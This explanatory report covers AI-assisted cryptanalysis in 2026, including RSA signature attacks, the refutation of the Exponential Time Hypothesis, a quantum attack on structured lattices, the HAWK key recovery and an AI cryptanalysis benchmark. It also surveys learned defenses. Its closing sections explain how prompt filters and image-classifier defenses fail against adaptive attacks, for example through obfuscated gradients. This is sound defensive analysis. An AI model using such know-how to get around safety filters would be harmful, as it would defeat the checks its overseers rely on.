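A scheme can also fail while the problem associated with it remains hard. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced attacks on RSA-1024, a key size that standards no longer recommend. The company's AI agents worked with researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the main result as an attack on digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a private key.

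Some RSA signature schemes add fixed data to a message before signing it, to make forgery harder. The agents found that this padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. The new attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600 for 1,024-bit keys, and it takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. It doesn't make factoring easier. Nobody has a reduction showing that forging such signatures requires factoring, so confidence that factoring is hard never fully extended to these schemes.

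DeepMind's agents also improved a way of factoring many keys of the same length together, which shares the heaviest computation among all of them. Each additional 1,024-bit key now takes a thirtieth of the work it took with earlier techniques. An estimate of the work needed to break one key therefore overstates the protection of keys in a large group. RSA-2048 still has a wide margin, because a 1,600-fold reduction in work removes about 11 bits of security, while moving from 1,024 to 2,048 bits adds about 30.

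Another Google result, announced on 25 November, concerns what mathematicians can prove about factoring. The number field sieve works well in practice, but its usual running-time formula depends on unproven assumptions about how numbers behave. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance published the best fully proven running-time bound in 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported a claimed improvement by Cogentic, a system of agents built on Google's Gemini 4. Google said that Cogentic had also written a computer-checked proof in Lean, but had not yet released the files.

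The bounds use the expression L[a, c] = exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)), where N is the number to factor. The 1992 bound is L[1/2, 1] and Cogentic's is L[1/3, 105], again leaving out smaller terms. The new bound grows more slowly because its a is smaller, but the 105 makes it enormous at any realistic size. For a 2,048-bit number, the old bound is about 2^146 steps and the new one is about 2^6400. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take at most 2^1024. The new bound falls below the old one only when N is about 60 trillion bits long.

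### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The largest theoretical upset of the autumn concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether n true-or false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and is satisfied when at least one of the three terms is true. Trying all assignments takes 2^n steps, and the best earlier algorithms take roughly 2^(0.39n).

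In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers could keep lowering the 0.39 in the exponent but could never bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to show that other problems have no fast algorithms.

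On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n goes to zero as n grows, which contradicts ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would fall below 0.39n only beyond about 2^550 variables.

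The real constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, the original version needs about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For formulas with as many clauses as variables, they lower the crossover from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also argues that no algorithm of the same general design can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The paper is a preprint written with Claude, but another researcher independently arrived at the figure of 2^33858.

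#### Checking the refutations

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company verified it in Lean the next day. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof a few hours after OpenAI and dated its discovery to the same day. Anthropic said it had also checked its proof in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper claims, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

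A Lean check leaves very little room for a gap in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, including its definition of running time. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime skeptic of ETH, are helping organize an independent review. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification. They also asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no pay, according to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

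The three were still treating the result as unconfirmed at the end of October, when they spoke to the news agency AFP for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), and they don't appear to have published a verdict since. Among other specialists, Brunner and colleagues state that ETH is false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), a preprint about search algorithms, says only that the two companies claim to have refuted it. Two separate announcements and two Lean checks make a basic error unlikely.

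#### What depended on it

Many results based on ETH still hold under a weaker assumption, with a tiny loss in the exponent. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to ruling out 3-SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms save too little to contradict it. Their saving is so small that translating a problem into 3-SAT can eliminate it. *Monotone Local Search* gives the example of problems whose solutions must form a connected network. A natural translation needs about n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor cancels the saving.

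AES, RSA and ML-KEM, the main US standard for quantum-resistant encryption, don't rest on ETH. An attacker could write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need thousands of variables for the cipher's internal steps, and the new algorithms are useless at that size. OpenAI's refutation has had one indirect effect. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed in late November, mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation to run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers.

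### Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and the digital signature standard ML-DSA. NIST published both standards in 2024 to replace systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break.

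#### Why the standards use structure

Plain LWE has large public keys, which consist mostly of random numbers. With 512 secret numbers, a public key needs at least a 512-by-512 grid of random numbers, or 262,144 entries. ML-KEM arranges the numbers into polynomials with n = 256 coefficients, and each polynomial in the public key determines a 256-by-256 block of the grid. Its smallest version has two polynomials in the secret and a two-by-two grid of polynomials in the public key, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 entries. Lattices with this repeating pattern are called module lattices, and the number of polynomials in the secret is the rank, k.

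Even with this saving, lattice systems send more data than the systems they replace. The middle version of ML-KEM sends 2,272 bytes to establish a key, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve system (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme built on unstructured lattices, needs more than 19,000 bytes even at its lowest security level.

Cryptographers already knew that such structure could be dangerous. In a June post on The cr.yp.to blog (2026), Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out that a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks Craig Gentry's system for computing on encrypted data when that system uses the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM. Gentry's system uses ideal lattices, which correspond to rank 1. Anthropic's algorithm also applies to higher ranks, as long as they are small.

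#### What the running time means

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), a quasi-polynomial running time that grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, raising n from 256 to 1,024 multiplies n^(log₂ n) by 2^36 and 2^n by 2^768.

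The O in the exponent hides a constant, and the rank adds to it, so the bound doesn't determine how many steps the algorithm takes at n = 256. If the exponent is exactly log₂ n, the algorithm takes 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which is within reach of ordinary computers. If the exponent is twice log₂ n, the algorithm takes 2^128 steps, about as many as trying every AES-128 key. If the exponent is 16 times log₂ n, the number of steps is 2^1024.

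CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favor the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The hidden multiplier must therefore be well above 16. The best earlier attacks take vastly less work, but still far too much to carry out.

The standards also reach higher security levels in a way that gives the new algorithm no known advantage. The algorithm's speedup appears as n increases, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises the rank k from 2 to 3 or 4. Because k appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, raising it makes the attack much slower. A version of ML-KEM that increased n instead would gain quantum security much more slowly than its designers expected.

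Anthropic also published a Lean formalization of the main claims, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported. This is useful because earlier claims of attacks on lattice problems have failed. Yilei Chen claimed a polynomial-time quantum attack in 2024 but withdrew the claim within days, after other researchers found a mistake. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed a result that would have broken even LWE without extra structure, and that claim failed too. A formal proof makes such failures less likely, but it can't establish what computing resources the attack would need at n = 256.

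### How much confidence remains

The assumptions arguably held where it matters during these months. Rumors that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 proved unfounded. Anthropic reported no faster attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), MIT's Vinod Vaikuntanathan said that the new attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth, and that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are what make people trust it. Failed attempts are stronger evidence when outsiders know how much effort went into them, and CIRG asked the companies to publish that information.

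The other reading is that confidence in structured problems has fallen, and Anthropic partly shares this view. The company still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms in a statement quoted in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), but said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It called the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach practical sizes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told NPR that this is a time of "enormous volatility for cryptography".

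In remarks to The Times relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, the mathematician Peter Scholze went further and warned that all public-key cryptography is in danger. He judged that breaking it is mathematically no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers for which a mathematician working with Claude had just claimed a proof. His comparison holds only if a fast attack, such as a fast factoring algorithm, exists. Nobody can prove that none does, and although ETH had stood for 27 years, decades of human failure are weaker evidence once machines can search for ideas that people missed.

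Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different questions. The new results don't lower the concrete security estimates for ML-KEM or RSA-2048, which are what someone choosing a system today needs. But someone encrypting records that must stay secret for 30 years has to consider how the attacks may develop, and for that purpose structured lattices look riskier than they did in October. Users can't always count on early theoretical warnings. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a quantum-resistant candidate built on a different problem, after it had survived years of public review.

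CIRG advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. NIST has chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. Some signature schemes need only a secure hash function, so they depend on the same kind of evidence as AES. Lattices have fewer alternatives for more elaborate tasks, such as computing on encrypted data, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has asked researchers to find some.

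## How public competitions select ciphers and discard weak ones

NIST chose AES from ciphers designed by outside teams. It asked for candidates in 1997, published every complete entry, and picked a winner after two years in which rival teams tried to break each other's ciphers. It has since run similar competitions for hash functions, for ciphers that fit on small devices, and for the quantum-resistant systems that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Most entries lose, and researchers have completely broken many of the losers.

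### From open call to standard

The 1997 call for submissions required a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and three key lengths, free for anyone to use. Each team had to supply a complete specification, working code and an explanation of its design choices. It also had to estimate how much work the known attacks would take, which gave rivals a precise claim to refute.

NIST accepted 15 of the 21 submissions in August 1998. Six cryptographers at the conference, including Biham, Schneier and Shamir, broke one of them, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, soon after its presentation. Their attack needed about 2^64 chosen messages and 2^64 steps instead of 2^128.

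A year later NIST cut the field to five finalists, and analysts spent another year studying them. In October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, designed by Daemen and Rijmen. NIST rated the security margin of another finalist, Serpent, as higher, but it considered Rijndael's margin adequate, and Rijndael was much faster in software.

NIST measures the security of schemes in its quantum-resistant competitions against AES. A scheme at level 1 must be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by key search, and level 5 corresponds to AES-256. In December 2025, NIST also encouraged researchers to look for errors in the candidates' specifications and security proofs, as well as for attacks (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

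### How many candidates fail

The 183 candidates that Fluri and colleagues collected came from these four competitions. Apart from AES, the counts leave out the winners.

| Competition | What NIST wanted | Candidates | Out in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2000 | Block cipher | 15 | 10 |
| SHA-3, 2008–2012 | Hash function | 50 | 37 |
| Lightweight, 2019–2023 | Cipher for small devices | 55 | 24 |
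| Post-quantum, from 2016 | Public-key encryption and signatures | 63 | 37 |

Of the 47 candidates with known practical breaks, only SIKE got past the second round. This count leaves out four candidates whose practical attacks run too slowly for the benchmark, and including them brings the total to 51, or 28%. One of the four, the signature scheme Rainbow, was a third-round finalist when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 how to recover a key in a weekend on a laptop. Late failures are therefore a little more common than one in 47 suggests.

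Daniel Bernstein found a higher failure rate in his 2023 paper *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, because he looked only at the post-quantum competition and also counted attacks that nobody could run. By his count, 48% of the 69 first-round submissions had failed. Of the 48 still unbroken when the first round ended, 25% failed later. The 28 that NIST picked for the second round had a higher failure rate, 36%, possibly because analysts concentrate on the schemes still in the competition. In an earlier survey, *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein had argued that a contest can also create risks, such as by spreading analysts across too many entries or rewarding designers who reduce their security margins for speed.

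NIST's current competition, for additional signature schemes, has narrowed from 40 candidates in 2023 to 14 and then to nine. Some entries were broken quickly. Twelve days after NIST published the first list, Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced a working forgery attack on EHTv3. The attack recovered an equivalent private key from 500,000 signatures in about 122 hours of processor time. The nine remaining candidates advanced in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). By August, a preprint, *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026), claimed an attack on one of the nine, requiring less computation than the benchmark for its security level.

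### Standards that aged out

Several widely used algorithms have failed after deployment. DES, for example, had too short a key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. An attacker defeats them by finding a collision, two files with the same fingerprint. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced MD5 collisions in 2004, and in 2008 another team used one to forge a certificate that browsers would have trusted. Wang's group also showed in 2005 that SHA-1 collisions should take about 2^69 steps instead of 2^80, but nobody published an actual collision until 2017. RC4, a cipher that Ron Rivest designed in 1987, produces output with detectable patterns, and the internet's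 standards body banned it from encrypted web connections in 2015.

None of these four came out of an open contest like the one that chose AES. IBM designed DES, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed it in secret. The NSA also designed SHA-1, Rivest designed MD5 himself, and RC4 was a trade secret until someone leaked it in 1994. No winner of a NIST competition has been broken in practice so far, but winning a contest doesn't guarantee that a cipher is secure. The European project eSTREAM picked eight stream ciphers in April 2008 and dropped one, F-FCSR-H, five months later because Martin Hell and Thomas Johansson had broken it in practice.

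Users of SHA-1 had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the first collision, enough time to replace the hash function, but users of SIKE would have had no such warning.

### How SIKE collapsed

SIKE let two people agree on a secret key. Its public keys were among the smallest in the post-quantum competition, and it passed three rounds of review. Researchers broke it completely a month after NIST advanced it to the fourth round, according to *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*.

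The scheme used elliptic curves and maps between them called isogenies. Each of two people took a secret path from a public starting curve through a long series of isogenies and published the curve where it ended. Finding a path between two such curves appears to be hard even for a quantum computer. But to let them combine their paths into a shared secret, each person also had to publish where their own path sent two particular points of the starting curve.

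Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points in an attack in July 2022. They relied on a theorem nicknamed "glue-and-split", which mathematicians had known since the late 1990s, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022). An attacker guesses the first few steps of the secret walk and uses the published points to glue two curves into a two-dimensional object. That object splits back into two curves if the guess is right, and almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore confirm the walk a few steps at a time instead of guessing all of it at once.

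The attack on SIKE broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core and its largest in about 21 hours. Longer keys couldn't have made it secure, because the attacker's work grew too slowly with key length. Reviewers had some reason for suspicion, because Christophe Petit had used the extra points SIKE reveals to attack lopsided variants of the scheme in 2017. But the path-finding problem itself remains unbroken, and the nine candidates of May 2026 include SQIsign, a signature scheme that depends on a closely related problem and doesn't reveal those points.

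### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among those nine. Its signatures took just 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic, which makes implementations simpler and safer. Its security depended on a newer problem than LWE.

A HAWK private key is a list of vectors that generate the grid of whole-number points in 2n dimensions, where n is 512 in the smaller standard version. The public key gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. Anyone who finds whole-number coordinates that match those lengths and angles can sign in the owner's name. Finding them is a special case of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

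To keep keys short, HAWK packs the coordinates into polynomials in a number ζ that satisfies ζ^n = −1. The packing creates symmetries. Replacing ζ with −ζ, for example, changes the sign of every odd power and leaves all sums and products consistent. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, report that earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only a different symmetry, complex conjugation. Their attack, which the two Anthropic researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview, uses the sign change:

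1. Let B be the private key and B′ the same key after the sign change. Some unknown matrix V satisfies B × V = B′.
2. The attacker can apply the sign change to the public key too. V links the original public key to the changed one, and this yields linear equations for V that contain only public numbers.
3. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
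4. The new lattice is nearly an ordinary grid. An algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can find its shortest vectors by solving shortest-vector problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions.
5. A further calculation turns V into a working private key.

The computation needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension, so a smaller dimension makes the attack much easier. In the table, the figure for one solution is a rough standard estimate, while the total is a count of logic gates that includes the many times an attacker may have to solve the problem.

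| Version | Dimension to solve | Cost of one solution | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | Keys recovered |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a practice target that HAWK's designers included for attackers. Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server. The two larger versions are still impractical to break. Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That fits the dimensions but not the estimated total work of attacking the larger versions, which is based on a cautious proven limit on how often the attacker must solve the problem. With the looser estimates that HAWK's designers used, the total work falls to about 2^81 and 2^147, close to half the original number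 of bits.

#### Who found what

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic. The person directing the work knew theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice expert. Two copies of the model explored the central idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

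Human researchers had already come close to solving the problem. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who knew a nontrivial symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of security bits, and Pulles presented this at NIST's conference in September 2025. Step 5 uses their calculation. Nobody had shown how to find such a symmetry from the public key. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it specifically asked for more analysis of the number system behind those polynomials. Saarinen (2026) observes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's team knew most of the ingredients well.

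Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, explaining on its website that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. The attack doesn't apply to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST had already selected. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a review of quantum-resistant assumptions, makes the same point.

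The break of HAWK was academic, but it ended the scheme's candidacy within a day. The attack on HAWK-512 takes 2^108 gates, which is too many for anyone to forge a signature but far below the level 1 benchmark of about 2^143, which the designers had claimed to meet.

### What AI models broke in the benchmark

The work on HAWK spent a large budget on one target. Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models more systematically, giving each model two hours and two attempts per scheme. The first tier of their benchmark contains 49 schemes with known practical breaks, namely the 47 NIST candidates and two others. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of them (65%), and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 (86%). About 78% of each model's successes exploited the scheme itself, and the rest exploited mistakes in the scheme's code. With 16 hours per scheme, Mythos 5 broke 47, taking just under nine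 hours to break SIKE.

Since these attacks are public, a model may have memorized some of them. The benchmark includes one check on this, the Korean signature scheme AIMer, whose efficient attack was published after the models' training data ended. No model reproduced that attack, but four models, including one from outside the main test, found simpler attacks that needed more data than the best published one. So the models could do some cryptanalysis without a memorized answer, though a single scheme is weak evidence.

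Most schemes in the second tier have no published practical attack. The models broke 14 of the tier's 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and two exploited design flaws that were apparently new.

SpoC, a candidate in the lightweight cryptography competition, encrypts a message and protects it against tampering. It normally scrambles its internal state with a public, reversible permutation before processing any data, but its 128-bit version skips this step when there is no data to process. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found that an attacker can work out the whole internal state with two queries, by comparing the outputs for an empty message and a one-block message. The attacker can then run the permutation backwards to recover the key.

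KINDI, a first-round post-quantum candidate, had a mistake in its security proof. Schemes of its type usually guard against altered ciphertexts by re-encrypting the decrypted message and checking that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a proof that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can decrypt to the same key. An attacker who sees which alterations the recipient accepts can gradually recover the private key.

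Both schemes had lost their competitions years earlier, and cheap AI analysis of such neglected schemes will probably raise the known failure rate. Cong Ling of Imperial College London, whose group had also been attacking HAWK, even imagined AI breaking every cryptosystem humans have designed. Saarinen is more optimistic, since AI can't find flaws that aren't there. The benchmark results so far are compatible with his view. The models successfully attacked only reduced versions of AES, and most of their other successes in the second tier were also against weakened schemes.

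### Attacks on the attacks

Claimed attacks also face public scrutiny. A month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described a polynomial-time attack on HAWK in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. The attack depended on four unproven assumptions about numbers. They said they had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

The attack repeats a random procedure until it succeeds, so its running time depends on how often the procedure succeeds. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with help from two AI models. At n = 8 it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries, and at n = 16 in none of 51. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, that one crucial step succeeds roughly once in n tries. The actual chance seemed to depend on the class number, a quantity that rose from about 242 to about 87,000 when n doubled. His *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*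 (2026) adds a computer-checked argument that, under stated assumptions, the running time is more than polynomial. Ling, one of the attack's authors, acknowledged that the assumption was wrong.

The two failed quantum attacks on lattices went through the same kind of review. Yilei Chen posted his in April 2024, and within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a bug in the last of its nine steps. Daniel Simon's August 2026 paper proposed an algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem that Regev had linked to lattices. Saarinen thought two of its lemmas looked wrong. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem. Simon posted a response in October, but the three know of no repair that gets around their theorem.

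Some claimed attacks take longer to confirm or refute. A 2026 paper proposes a quasi-polynomial attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme that has just become an international standard. The paper's main result is a way to tell public keys from random data, which wouldn't by itself let anyone read a message. Getting from that result to decryption depends on a conjecture, and by mid-August Saarinen had found neither convincing evidence for it nor a refutation.

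### Is AES just the survivor?

AES looks durable partly because NIST discarded its weaker rivals. If people submit enough ciphers and analysts reject each one that fails, any cipher that remains will have a clean record, even if it survived by luck.

The evidence gathered since 2000 keeps this from being a serious problem for AES. NIST chose Rijndael that year without knowing what later attackers would find, so the 25 years since then are a new test. If a weak cipher had been selected, it could have been broken at any time in those years, as F-FCSR-H was within five months of its own selection.

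The losing finalists provide another check, because nobody selected them for surviving later attacks. The AES, SHA-3 and lightweight competitions had 17, and none has a known practical break at full strength. For the post-quantum competition, Fluri and colleagues count 11 losing candidates that reached the third round or later, and two of those, SIKE and Rainbow, have been broken. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and analysts study losers less than winners. Still, the pattern suggests that durability depends on the kind of scheme as well as on selection, since public-key schemes require mathematical structure.

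A simple calculation shows how much selection can accomplish. Suppose that a share p of the entries is truly strong, that strong entries always survive, and that analysts catch a weak one with probability d. The chance that a randomly chosen survivor is strong is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If half the entries are strong and analysts catch 90% of the weak ones, an entry that survives has a 91% chance of being strong. If only one entry in a hundred is strong, that chance drops to 9%, and analysts would have to catch 99% of the weak ones to raise it to 50%. If no entry is strong, the chance is zero whatever share of the weak ones analysts catch.

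Two conditions therefore have to hold before selection can produce something like AES. The first is an exact win condition, which keeps d high because designers can't dispute whether an attack succeeded. HAWK's designers had claimed a specific level of security, and they gave up within a day when an attack went below it, even though nobody could run that attack against the versions proposed for use. The second is that at least one entry is strong. Otherwise, the competition selects a weak design that nobody has broken yet. Defenses against small changes to images come close to meeting the first condition because they have an exact ε limit, so their record against adaptive attacks mainly tests the second.

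## How learned defenses have fared against adaptive attacks

Researchers have publicly attacked defenses against small image changes for about a decade, under an exact rule for what counts as a break, and most of those defenses have failed. Apart from defenses with a mathematical proof, nearly all those that have held up use adversarial training. The best of them still misclassifies about a quarter of the images in a standard test when attacked. Defenses for language models are newer but have had similar results so far.

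### Why a defense can pass its authors' tests

Testing a defense only against attacks that predate it makes it easy to overrate. A filter trained on known malicious prompts will usually catch most of the prompts on a public list, but that is poor evidence of how it will handle prompts written to evade it. Attackers look for inputs unlike the ones developers tested, so developers can't assume, as they can in most of machine learning, that future inputs will resemble their test inputs.

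A defense can also seem stronger than it is because it interferes with the attacker's search. The usual attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, so anything that spoils the gradient makes the attack fail, even if many misclassified images still lie within the ε limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways this happens. Rounding pixel values produces a function made of flat steps, whose gradient is zero or undefined almost everywhere. Random changes to the input make each gradient a noisy estimate. Long chains of repeated computation can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large. Attackers have a general method for getting around each of these. They can compute the gradient from a smooth approximation of the steps, average it over many random draws, or restate the problem to remove the long chain.

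The results of an evaluation often show when its attack was too weak. An attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attacker who is allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace it with a picture of something else. If an evaluation finds otherwise, the attack was weak, and its failure is not evidence that the defense works.

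### Image defenses from 2018 to 2020

In their 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the defenses relied on spoiled gradients. The researchers tailored an attack to each of these and broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set. The six were left with between 0% and 9% accuracy on attacked images, and the seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. These figures are for each method alone, although some designers had proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The other two papers both proposed forms of adversarial training.

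Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen more defenses from top conferences. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported on every one, so their result didn't depend on leaving out failed attacks. All thirteen fell well short of their claimed accuracy, and most did no better than a baseline model without the defense.

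By then nearly all defense papers included adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But their authors had often reused an attack designed for a different defense. Others had given the attack a goal that didn't match fooling the model, so even a perfect search would have missed images that fooled it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do better, and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses acknowledged that their attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

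In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was worried because the defenses had failed in much the same way as the earlier ones, by making the gradient hard to follow. Their designers knew about this mistake and had argued at length that they weren't making it.

### Adversarial training

Developers who use adversarial training attack the model while they are training it. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average error on the training examples. The version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018 looks for the weights that solve

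min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image and L the model's error. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most damaging change within the limit. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with the same many-step gradient attack that an outsider would use. They then adjust the weights to classify the attacked images correctly, attack the adjusted model, and repeat. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks is much less effective, because the attacks don't change as the model does.

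RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they withstand attacks. It runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each model and lowers the model's score if somebody finds a better attack. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each color value in a photograph by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under the best known attack |
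|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model as of April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured the 2018 model's accuracy under attack at 47%, and years of better attacks have lowered it by only about three points. This is probably the closest a learned defense has come to a good cipher, which loses security slowly and in small amounts.

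Progress has been slow. The best model dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. An attacker can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that all 98 defended models in this test were published between 2018 and 2024. Either nobody has beaten the record since, or nobody has submitted the model that did. On a harder version with 100 categories, the best model on RobustBench classifies only 42.66% of images correctly under attack.

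The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points when sorting images into ten categories and 17.5 points with 100. Training a model to resist a small change to every pixel also gives it only limited protection against changes measured in another way.

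### Twelve defenses for language models

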